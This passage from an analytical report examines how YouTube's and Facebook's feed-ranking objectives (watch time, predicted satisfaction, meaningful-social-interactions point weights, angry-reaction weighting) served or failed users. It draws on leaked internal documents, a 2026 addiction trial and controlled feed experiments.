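This error could also change how videos rank. Suppose a second video has a misleading thumbnail that attracts 200 clicks per 1,000 impressions, but people leave after 30 seconds. It earns the same 6,000 seconds of viewing as the first video, but its odds are 6,000/800, or 7.5, so it ranks higher. The error therefore favours videos with many clicks, which was the problem watch time was meant to solve. The error would be small at ordinary click rates, but even an exact estimate of watch time would not show whether the viewer was glad to have watched.

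### Surveys and competing objectives

Goodrow admits in a 2021 post that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language, and writes that YouTube doesn't want viewers to regret what they watch. The company therefore asks some users to rate a video from one to five stars. It calls time spent on videos rated four or five stars "valued watchtime". Few people respond, so YouTube trained a model to predict how any user would rate any video. It tests the model on ratings kept out of the training data.

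Valued watch time still counts minutes. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of giving a high rating to a clear five-minute repair video, and a 40% chance of giving a high rating to a rambling 20-minute video on the same repair. If the user would watch either one in full, the expected valued watch time is 4.5 minutes for the short video and 8 minutes for the long one. A feed that ranked by this measure alone would put the long video first, even though the user probably wouldn't rate it highly.

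*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues at Google, 2019) divides YouTube's ranking objectives into engagement, which includes clicks and time spent, and satisfaction, which includes likes, dismissals and ratings. The system predicts each of these and combines the predictions into a final score by weighted multiplication, so the weights determine how much each prediction matters. Engineers set the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction, but the paper does not disclose their values.

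In a 2019 paper, Zhao and other YouTube engineers describe the "misalignment between user implicit feedback and true user utility" as a critical issue for ranking systems in their industry. They point out that a user can click on a video and end up not liking it, and that people often click on a video only because it is near the top, so the ranking shapes its own training data.

The paper's main technical contribution is a way to handle conflicting predictions. A single network that predicts clicks, viewing time and ratings can do worse at each when these behaviours have little in common. The new design contains several smaller networks, called experts, and learns which to use for each prediction. In live tests on YouTube, a version with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey ratings by 3.07%, compared with 0.1% and 1.89% for an older design of the same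 size.

More accurate predictions can therefore improve both engagement and satisfaction. Once predictions stop improving, giving satisfaction more weight may reduce viewing time, and YouTube has to decide how much to give up. The published tests do not show how it makes that choice. Zhao and colleagues also report that a separate correction, which removes the advantage videos get from being near the top, raised engagement by 0.24%, but they give no figure for satisfaction.

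Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, cites the 2019 paper in arguing that YouTube still puts engagement before people's well-being. But the paper does not give the weights for its objectives, so readers cannot tell whether satisfaction dominates the ranking or has almost no effect on it.

### Whether a predicted answer is a better proxy

Viewers rate videos directly in surveys, so their answers can reveal failures that viewing time misses, such as recommending a video that someone watches to the end and then rates two stars. But YouTube ranks mostly by predicted answers, which it infers from other data. If viewing time were the model's only input, and longer viewing generally went with higher ratings, ranking by predicted answers would put videos in the same order as ranking by viewing time. Any improvement has to come from other information, such as the video's subject or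 other viewers' ratings. For instance, if people often finish celebrity gossip videos and then rate them poorly, the model can learn to recommend fewer of them.

The model infers survey answers largely from behaviour, so its predictions probably share many of engagement's errors and add less than an independent measure would. Zhao and colleagues note that explicit feedback is impractical to collect on a large scale. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes explicit satisfaction signals as extremely sparse, and finds that most existing methods still rely on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline training data.

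YouTube tests its model on survey answers held back from training. This measures how well the model predicts the ratings of people who answer surveys, who may differ from people who ignore them. The test also averages errors over all rated videos, so it can miss larger errors at the top of the feed, where the videos that the model overrates end up.

The survey question also asks about only one video, so the answers can miss regret about a whole evening of watching. A user might give four stars to each of twelve videos and still wish they had gone to bed after the third, but all twelve would count as valued watch time. A predicted survey answer is probably a better proxy for user benefit than watch time, since it lets regret about a single video affect the ranking.

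YouTube's later work has kept this blind spot. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*, describe a small model that learns how to combine the predictions so as to maximise "long-term user satisfaction", while keeping secondary objectives above set minimums. YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, then on the home page and in Shorts, its feed of short videos. The simplest version, with one objective, ranks each video by:

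score = [p(click) / (p(click) + p(leave))] × (future satisfaction after a click − future satisfaction after leaving)

Here p(click) is the chance that a user who looks at the video in the list clicks on it, and p(leave) is the chance that they abandon the list at that point. The first version of the system raised YouTube's satisfaction metric by 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding p(leave) raised it by another 0.66%.

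This formula gives leaving a value because people may return to YouTube by another route and enjoy something there. It gives no value to sleep, homework or an evening with friends unless they affect later viewing. Kleinberg and colleagues' model includes the value of that time away as W.

The word "long-term" also needs some caution, because Wu and colleagues train the system on the past few days of user behaviour and their live tests lasted for weeks. Those periods are long enough to penalise a video that annoys people into leaving, but probably too short to detect a gradual change in mood or sleep. The objective also adds up satisfaction as it occurs, which can create the incentive to change users' preferences that Carroll and colleagues describe. Wu and colleagues report no test for this, though a horizon of a few days would limit the incentive.

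### Borderline content

YouTube does not always follow viewers' satisfaction ratings either. Goodrow writes that a viewer may report being very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. In 2019 the company began to demote what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules without doing so. Human evaluators judge whether sample videos are misleading, insensitive or potentially harmful, and a model trained on these judgements applies them to all of YouTube.

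YouTube reported a 70% drop in the time US viewers spent watching borderline content recommended to them from channels they did not subscribe to. By March 2021 it had extended the change to every market where it operates, according to its factsheet, *How YouTube recommends videos*. It aims to keep views of such recommended content below 0.5% of all views. People watch a billion hours of YouTube a day, so 0.5% of views would amount to 5 million hours a day if those views were of average length.

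The 70% figure shows that YouTube can sharply reduce exposure to a category of video when it decides to. But it covers only one route of exposure and doesn't measure whether anyone was better informed or better off. YouTube also doesn't explain who classified the videos it counted. If the same model demoted and counted them, any video it missed would have been neither demoted nor counted. Researchers outside the company have tried to test YouTube's recommendations using their own methods.

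An earlier change gives some support to the argument that optimizing for engagement corrects its own mistakes in the long run. In 2015 YouTube noticed sensational tabloid videos on people's home pages and demoted them. Goodrow reports that this raised total watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months. The feed had apparently been promoting videos that earned views at the time but reduced viewing later, so demoting them served both the company's interest in watch time and its users' interest in better videos. If the tabloid videos had kept people watching, watch time would not have revealed the problem.

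### Watch time on trial in Los Angeles

YouTube now says it aims mainly for viewer satisfaction. When asked in 2021 whether the system prioritises watch time, Goodrow told Tubefilter that satisfaction matters most "after responsibility". In 2025, Todd Beaupré of YouTube said the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do, Search Engine Journal reported. By that account, clicks and watch time are still important signals.

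In 2026, a Los Angeles jury examined YouTube's earlier emphasis on watch time. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as K.G.M. or Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, and the last two settled before trial. US law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

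When Goodrow testified on 23 February, Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, questioned him about the billion-hour goal and told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the company's share price, according to Channels TV's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). Goodrow replied that "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," a statement Dawn also reported, and defended watch time as a measure of the value that users get. Lanier's side also produced internal documents in which the company discussed addictive features, according to ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6 hours daily on platforms*. Goodrow denied that YouTube was addictive and said that his own children's five to six hours a day on YouTube and Instagram were "very good" for them.

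Goodrow's statement about maximising time may well be true of the present system, which has several objectives, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2012 post in which YouTube told uploaders that it favoured videos that increased viewing time. Such documents can show what a company wanted and which risks its staff discussed, but not how many users the design harmed or how badly, unless the company measured this and recorded the results.

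Huamani and Ortutay's *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026) reports that Google's lawyers argued in opening statements that YouTube is not social media and that Kaley was not addicted. They told jurors that she had averaged only 29 minutes a day on YouTube over the previous five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Lawyer Sees No Addiction From Half Hour of Videos* (2026). That is close to the 32-minute average calculated above for all users. But the five-year period began when she was about 15, so it leaves out the childhood use central to her claim, and an average can include periods of much heavier viewing.

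On 25 March, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms. It also found that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in harming Kaley (Huamani and Ortutay, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*). The suit also alleged that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta was responsible for 70% of the total (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026), which leaves $1.8 million for YouTube.

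The jurors had to decide whether negligent design contributed to one person's injury. They did not have to estimate how common such injuries are, or separate the effect of the ranking objective from that of autoplay and other features. The verdict could still influence thousands of similar lawsuits, according to ABC News. The trial judge refused both companies a new trial in June 2026, and YouTube appealed in July, less than a week after Meta did.

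## Facebook's internal documents: the 2018 meaningful-social-interactions change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its main feed would favour posts that get people interacting with each other, which it presented as better for users' well-being than a feed that merely keeps them watching. It called its new metric "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). Much of what outsiders know about MSI comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed in 2021. Her lawyers gave them to the US financial regulator and to Congress, and 17 news organisations obtained redacted copies, as Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. The documents cover how staff chose the metric's weights, what they found when they checked the results, and which fixes their managers rejected.

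### The announcement and the research behind it

Facebook already ranked posts by how many people reacted to, commented on or shared them. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), who ran the News Feed, announced that it would also prioritise posts that start conversations. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful interactions (Fortune, 2018). He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. According to Axios, the company would stop treating time spent as a measure of success and look at engagement such as comments.

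A month earlier, in *Hard Questions*, Ginsberg and Burke (2017) of Facebook had set out the research behind the change. They distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as messaging friends or commenting on their posts. In one experiment at the University of Michigan, students randomly assigned to read Facebook for ten minutes ended the day in a lower mood than those assigned to post and chat with friends on it. In a study by Facebook and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University, people who sent or received more messages, comments and timeline posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The improvements were larger when the exchanges were with close friends, and broadcasting status updates to everyone was not enough.

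These results support encouraging personal exchanges between people who know each other. They give much weaker support for ranking posts by how many comments they attract, which none of the studies tested. Liking a post is an action that would earn points under MSI, but Ginsberg and Burke also cite a survey in which people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health. They add that the causes are unclear.

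Facebook did accept a loss of viewing time, but most accounts confuse the change that caused it with the one announced in January 2018. The whole loss came before that announcement. In its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) reported that it had reduced time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day, partly by showing fewer viral videos. That was about 5% of the total, according to the BBC's *Facebook users spending less time online*. It equals about two minutes a day for each of the 1.4 billion people who used Facebook daily.

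The evidence on how MSI affected time spent is contradictory. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), who first described the documents on MSI in the *Wall Street Journal* report *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, wrote that time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted. But Metz cites an internal research note from November 2019 which found that MSI had increased News Feed viewing time, revenue and the number of daily users during 2018. Both could be true if people spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook, or if the effect changed over the year.

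### The decline in posting

Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change, which it publicised less. Likes, comments and reshares fell through 2017, and for years people had been posting less about their own lives. Hagey and Horwitz report that managers feared users might eventually leave. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that Facebook's teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they concluded that the amount of video and other professional content was probably part of the problem.

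The two motives are compatible. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and added that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. This is the retention defence from the theory section. The commercial motive matters mainly because it let Facebook judge MSI a success if comments recovered and people kept coming back, without measuring anyone's well-being.

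### How the metric counts interactions

Staff built the first version in just over a month at the end of 2017. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got a few extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The weights therefore reflect what users valued and also what made them post more. Metz gives the values that Facebook chose for the first half of 2018:

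| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. (Hagey and Horwitz give slightly different values for replies to invitations, but agree on the rest.) Facebook then multiplied the points based on how close the two people were, by 0.5 if their only connection was a shared group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

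The surveys supported the multipliers, since people cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction. They gave less support to the points for reshares. Many users didn't much value having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends, yet even a reshare without text received five times as many points as a like. A five-word comment received 30 points whether it was an insult or a condolence, and Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society objected that Facebook apparently hadn't asked people about the content of posts or comments.

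An invented example shows what follows from this. Suppose 1,000 people see an article about caring for an old dog, and another 1,000 see a list that mocks one group of people:

| | Dog article | Mocking list |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 100 (100 points) | 10 (10 points) |
| Emoji reactions | 4 "love" (20 points) | 20 "angry" (100 points) |
| Significant comments | 2 (60 points) | 15 (450 points) |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 10 (50 points) |
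| Total | 180 points | 610 points |

Almost twice as many people responded to the dog article, and nearly all of them liked it, but the mocking list earned more than three times the points. Even if everyone who responded to the list was a stranger and everyone who responded to the article was a friend, with a multiplier of 1, the list would still score higher, by 183 points to 180. A feed that correctly predicts these responses and ranks posts by the resulting points will put the list first.

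Another part of the system looked beyond the user's own response. Facebook's staff called it "downstream MSI". It raised a post's rank if the model predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it travelled down a chain of reshares. Suppose our user's own response to a friend's holiday photo is worth an expected 3 points, and her response to an alarming news post is worth 1. She has a 5% chance of resharing the news post to 200 friends, and each of them would contribute another point on average. That adds 0.05 × 200 × 1 = 10 points, so the news post now beats the photo by 11 to 3. (These numbers are invented, and the real model was surely more complicated.)

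Every term in the general formula for a ranking score was a prediction about what the user would do with the item. Downstream MSI adds the activity that the platform can get from other people by showing the user the item. Even if every comment perfectly indicated a benefit to its writer, most of the news post's score would not measure whether the user shown the post benefits.

### What staff found after the launch

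MSI had some of the intended effects. Tests in August 2018 showed that it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day, according to Hagey and Horwitz. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer, many felt that the quality of their feeds had declined. An improving metric alongside worsening user opinion is what a company should see when the metric is a poor proxy for user benefit.

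That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that MSI rewarded divisive material. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race. If all the comments counted as significant and none of the shares had text, the list earned the equivalent of 545,000 likes before any multiplier. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had an interest in the matter, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018.

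Facebook's own data supported part of Peretti's complaint. In November 2018, a researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments below them were more negative. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. Metz reports the researcher's conclusion that the financial incentives Facebook created did not appear to be "aligned with our mission". This was a correlation, and a story that provokes negative comments may attract clicks for other reasons. Even so, a publisher who wanted traffic had little reason to avoid provoking people. A team of data scientists who took up the complaint wrote that "our approach has had unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

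Political parties told Facebook much the same. In April 2019, two of its researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative. The team said it had made this change because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India.

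These are parties' accounts of their own conduct, and a party that campaigns negatively has a reason to blame someone else. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an analysis by the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Spanish pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after the Catalan clashes of autumn 2017. The clashes could explain much of that rise. Still, publishers and parties in several countries had little in common except Facebook's ranking, and the published weights would give all of them the incentive they described. Exploiting a proxy in this way is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, and the publishers and parties told Facebook they were doing it.

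### Reshares, and the fixes Facebook declined

Staff traced much of the trouble to reshares. Internal memos described misinformation, toxicity and violent content as "inordinately prevalent" among reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Other staff later focused on downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions). In early tests, lowering its influence on the ranking of civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

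The team then asked to extend it to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, presented the idea to Zuckerberg. In April 2020 she wrote to colleagues that he was open to testing it but didn't think Facebook could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Zuckerberg may have had good reason to be cautious, because reducing reshares also limits the spread of harmless posts that people enjoy. But under the stated condition, changes meant to correct MSI's flaws were judged by their effect on MSI. If a change removes 1,000 quarrels from the feed, MSI falls by up to 30 points for each long comment that people no longer write, and that fall counts against the change. A company that applies this test will tend to reject the most important corrections.

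Restricting the fix to civic and health posts was also impractical in many countries at risk of unrest, because Facebook's software for recognising civic content missed much of it there, according to *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated post by staff who worked on societal violence. The staff planned a month-long experiment that would remove the sharing part of downstream MSI for all content in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. It would also test demoting deep reshares and slowing down posts that were spreading fast. Each of the three measures would apply to 1% of users, with another 1% as a control group. The staff preferred such measures partly because they don't require anyone to judge individual posts. The outcomes they planned to compare included inflammatory content, misinformation, MSI and the number of sessions, but the post doesn't mention asking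 users about their experience.

That April, Zuckerberg's feedback also ended a staff proposal to reduce the reach of pages that pursued "manufactured virality". TIME reported that these pages accounted for 64% of views of misinformation from pages but only 19% of all page views. Staff dropped the work in favour of projects with a "clearer integrity impact".

Facebook's demotion of suspect posts sometimes had no effect. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that the average post had a ranking score of a few hundred, but a data scientist discovered in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Facebook demoted suspect posts by halving their scores, so a suspect post with a billion points still had 500 million and stayed at the top of the feed. An auditor who checked only whether the demotion existed and ran as designed would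 have found nothing wrong.

### The angry reaction

The documents are most detailed about the emoji reactions that Facebook had added to the like button in 2016. Merrill and Oremus report how the weight of the angry one changed:

| Date | Points for an angry reaction | Treatment of other emoji reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Same weight |
| 2018 | 4 | Same weight |
| 2020 | 1.5 | Same weight |
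| September 2020 | 0 | "Love" and "sad" set at 2 |

Facebook reasoned that a reaction takes slightly more effort than a like and suggests the post made a stronger impression. It told the news site Mashable in 2017 that reactions counted "a little more than likes". A staff member had warned early on that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. Zuckerberg once suggested in public that users could click the angry face to express dislike, although doing so made Facebook show them more such posts.

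The *Washington Post* headline suggests that Facebook singled out anger for extra weight. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects, fairly, that "love" earned the same five points and that Facebook kept revising the weights. Techdirt also writes that the 2018 cut applied only to anger, but Metz found that Facebook still weighted all reactions equally in December 2019, which is consistent with the *Post*'s account.

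Angry reactions were a small part of the total. A 2020 document lists weekly counts of 63 billion likes, 11 billion "love" reactions and 429 million angry ones. At five points per emoji, the angry ones would have supplied less than 2% of the points from these three. But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. An average over all posts would have hidden this problem, as in the earlier example of one bait item among 1,000.

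Staff proposed a lower weight for anger in July 2019, but someone stopped the plan at the last minute. A colleague later explained that "the voice of caution won out", meaning that Facebook preferred not to distinguish between emotions. The concern has some merit, since staff pointed out that anger is a core human emotion and can be essential to protest against corrupt governments. But giving every emotion a weight of four was already a judgement about how much anger should count, and Facebook had made it with less evidence than staff had for lowering the weight.

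Further research found that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. Facebook then cut all reactions to 1.5 points, and later set the angry reaction to zero. According to Metz, staff had also considered 0.5 points and asked the communications department which number would be easier to defend in public.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Merrill and Oremus don't report how large these effects were. Facebook also raised the weight of two friendlier reactions and stopped counting single-character comments around the same time, so the cut may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, the result undermines the assumption that a safer feed must reduce engagement. Facebook could have learned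 this a year earlier by testing the proposal in an experiment.

The cut did not change the larger weights. In the example above, if the other points stayed the same, the mocking list's score would fall from 610 to 510 and the dog article's from 180 to 168. The list would still rank well ahead because most of its points come from comments.

### A better proxy that failed anyway

Facebook introduced MSI as an improvement on time spent, and it had better evidence behind it. The company had cited published research, surveyed tens of thousands of people and adjusted for how close the people interacting were. Time spent has no comparable link to well-being. If a metric with this much support can push publishers and political parties towards provocation within a year, good evidence for a proxy at the time of its adoption is not enough to show that it will keep tracking user benefit.

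The evidence that comments went along with feeling less lonely came from a time when people weren't competing for comments and those who commented a lot were mostly talking to friends. Once Facebook ranked by comments, it also favored posts that drew them for other reasons, and arguments with strangers produce comments easily. For *What Are Meaningful Social Interactions in Today’s Media Landscape?*, Litt, Zhao and colleagues, including Burke, asked more than 4,600 people in the United States, India and Japan to describe a recent interaction. They found that people consider an interaction meaningful when it has an emotional, informational or tangible impact, and a count of long comments captures little of that.

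In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September it had moved 11 countries to a mixture of MSI and recommended video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of sessions. Facebook noticed quickly when MSI stopped serving growth and changed course within months, but it took more than two years to act on the warnings about anger.

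### Facebook's defence

Facebook disputed the press's account of these documents. In *What the Wall Street Journal got wrong*, Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, called it "just plain false" that Facebook ignores inconvenient research, and accused reporters of cherry-picking quotations from complex debates (Clegg, 2021). He argued that some of the fixes researchers propose have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, and that declining one therefore does not prove bad faith. Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the coverage was a coordinated effort to use leaked documents selectively, as Vanian (2021) reports in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*.

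The documents are an incomplete record. Haugen chose what to copy, and a staff memo may give only one employee's opinion. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, describes a 2018 internal presentation on whether ranking was good for users at all, and notes that colleagues disagreed with it in the comments. The same journalists published an internal series on the MSI metric without its first and third parts, which they considered too sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often Facebook accepted advice from researchers. These limits cast less doubt on the weights and dates, which Facebook did not dispute in its replies.

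On politics, the company's fullest statement is Facebook's *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, a memo to staff from autumn 2021. It makes several points:

- Polarisation in the United States began to rise decades before social media existed.
- It has fallen in a number of countries where social media use is high, which is hard to explain if Facebook is the main cause.
- Polarising content and misinformation also circulate on messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which have no ranking algorithm.
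- A feed with more posts from friends and family will naturally include the "rogue uncle" with extreme views, and Facebook has reduced hate speech to about 0.05% of what people see.

These are good arguments against the claim that Facebook is the chief cause of polarisation. The staff who studied MSI made a narrower claim, that the ranking rewarded negative posts and that publishers and parties responded to that incentive. Their claim can be true even in a country where polarisation is falling for other reasons. Tech Policy Press similarly criticises Clegg's later statement that there is little evidence Meta's platforms "alone" cause partisan hostility, because hardly anyone claims they do.

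The company's best defence is that it said it was willing to lose viewing time. In *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*, Zuckerberg asks whether a company that put profit first would knowingly make a change that led people to spend less time on Facebook. He adds that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. The January 2018 announcement supports him, because he publicly predicted the loss in it. But the company also expected to regain the comments and posts it was losing, and he wrote at the time that the change would be good for business in the long term. The November 2019 note on rising feed time and revenue suggests that the loss of viewing time was smaller than he expected, or short-lived.

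ABC News (2021) reported that Haugen also said the company tied employees' bonuses to MSI. Some months before she went public, Facebook (2021) told the US Senate that its staff evaluations do "not turn on any single goal or metric". Both statements could be accurate, since a bonus can depend on several metrics, including MSI.

Zuckerberg also warned that if critics use a company's research against it, other companies will conclude that it is "safer not to look at all". This is a real drawback of relying on leaks, and a reason to require every large platform to do such research. Facebook's staff found most of these problems with surveys, simple correlations and small experiments, all of which a regulator could require without any new science.

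### The feed since 2021

In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely someone was to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics. This was a partial version of the change that Zuckerberg had declined to make broadly in 2020, but it applied only to political content, and Facebook kept using the same signals for other subjects.

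*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) uses almost 7.9 billion reactions to news organisations' posts as a proxy for how many people saw them, and finds that visibility declined over this period. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed the policy and said it would bring political content back into people's feeds. Within four years, the company had decided that engagement was a poor guide to political posts and then decided to go back to using it, without having to show either time which feed left users better off.

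The feed has also moved away from the 2018 announcement's focus on friends and family. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes a system that suggests reels (short videos), events, live video, and posts from pages and groups a user may not follow. A separate system ranks posts from accounts the user follows. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, notes that the models and their inputs "change frequently", which limits how long a yearly audit stays accurate.

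Meta now describes its objectives in general terms. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* says that Instagram orders posts by predicting what a user will find "most valuable and relevant". Among the signals that help it predict what is meaningful on Facebook, Meta calls likes, comments and reshares "explicit signals" and viewing a post an implicit one. Facebook users can also state a preference directly with "Show more" and "Show less" buttons.

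Meta's definition of an explicit signal could matter legally, because the Commission's guidelines on minors and the proposed KIDS Act both depend on what counts as an engagement signal. If a regulator accepted that definition, a furious comment under a post would count as an explicit signal, even though the commenter has not asked for more posts like it. A feed built on the 2018 weights could then pass for one based on what users say they want.

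## Controlled experiments on engagement ranking and user benefit

Facebook's managers judged proposed fixes to the feed largely by their effect on MSI, from which they could learn little about whether users were better off. Researchers can test that more directly with a controlled experiment, in which they assign people at random to different feeds, or to a break from the service, and then measure how they feel. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups is probably an effect of the feed or the break. Such evidence is scarce. Moehring, an economist who has studied Reddit's feed, attributes this mainly to the difficulty of studying ranking on social media, including platforms' reluctance to share data and experiments with outsiders.

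Many of the results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people or posts differ from one another. In a bell-shaped distribution, a gain of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to the 54th, and a gain of 0.5 SD would move them to the 69th.

### Whether users want what the feed selects

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see more like it. Everyone rated both feeds, so each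 participant served as their own control.

Users rated tweets from the engagement feed 0.06 SD higher overall than those from the chronological feed, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. The overall improvement is very small for a system that predicted ten types of engagement, since a chronological feed uses no information about what a tweet contains or who might like it. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same ranking makes people spend more time on the service. Someone who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users much preferred the engagement feed.

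Tweets in the engagement feed also expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed (by 0.47 SD), and they left readers feeling angrier (0.27 SD), more anxious (0.12 SD) and sadder (0.09 SD), but also happier (0.12 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, anxious and sad, reasoning that platforms test their algorithms for retention and that people return to services that make them feel good. For political tweets, anger was the dominant emotion, and readers came away with a lower opinion of the other side.

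The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they had rated highest. These tweets were less angry and less partisan, and they made readers happier. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. This weakens the case for using stated preferences to make feeds less divisive, since people may sincerely want to hear their opponents insulted. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side.

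The 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study has clear limits. Its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, and they rated tweets one by one instead of scrolling. The third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. The study also measured responses at only one point in time, so it could not show whether people who got the third feed for a year would be glad of it.

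Facebook had noticed a similar gap between what people do and what they say. In a 2018 note, Zuckerberg wrote that posts get more engagement as they approach the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by experts convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, quotes the note and disputes his description of the pattern as natural. It argues that ranking helps create the pattern, because people who post learn what the feed rewards.

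### What changes when the ranking changes

Surveys about individual posts don't show whether a different feed would affect people's lives. In the largest test of this, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election to study more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen group on each service saw posts in reverse chronological order while a control group kept the usual ranking.

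People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, about a fifth less on Facebook, according to George Washington University's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023). They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Removing reshared posts from people's feeds did not change political attitudes either in a companion experiment, as the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* summarises. Facebook's own staff had traced much of the trouble with MSI to reshares, but they objected to what spread through the feed and what publishers chose to post, which an experiment on individual users' opinions can't test.

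The fall in time spent is hard to interpret because an engagement metric counts it as a loss whatever the reason. The chronological feed may have been duller, so that people lost something they valued, or it may have made it easier for them to stop.

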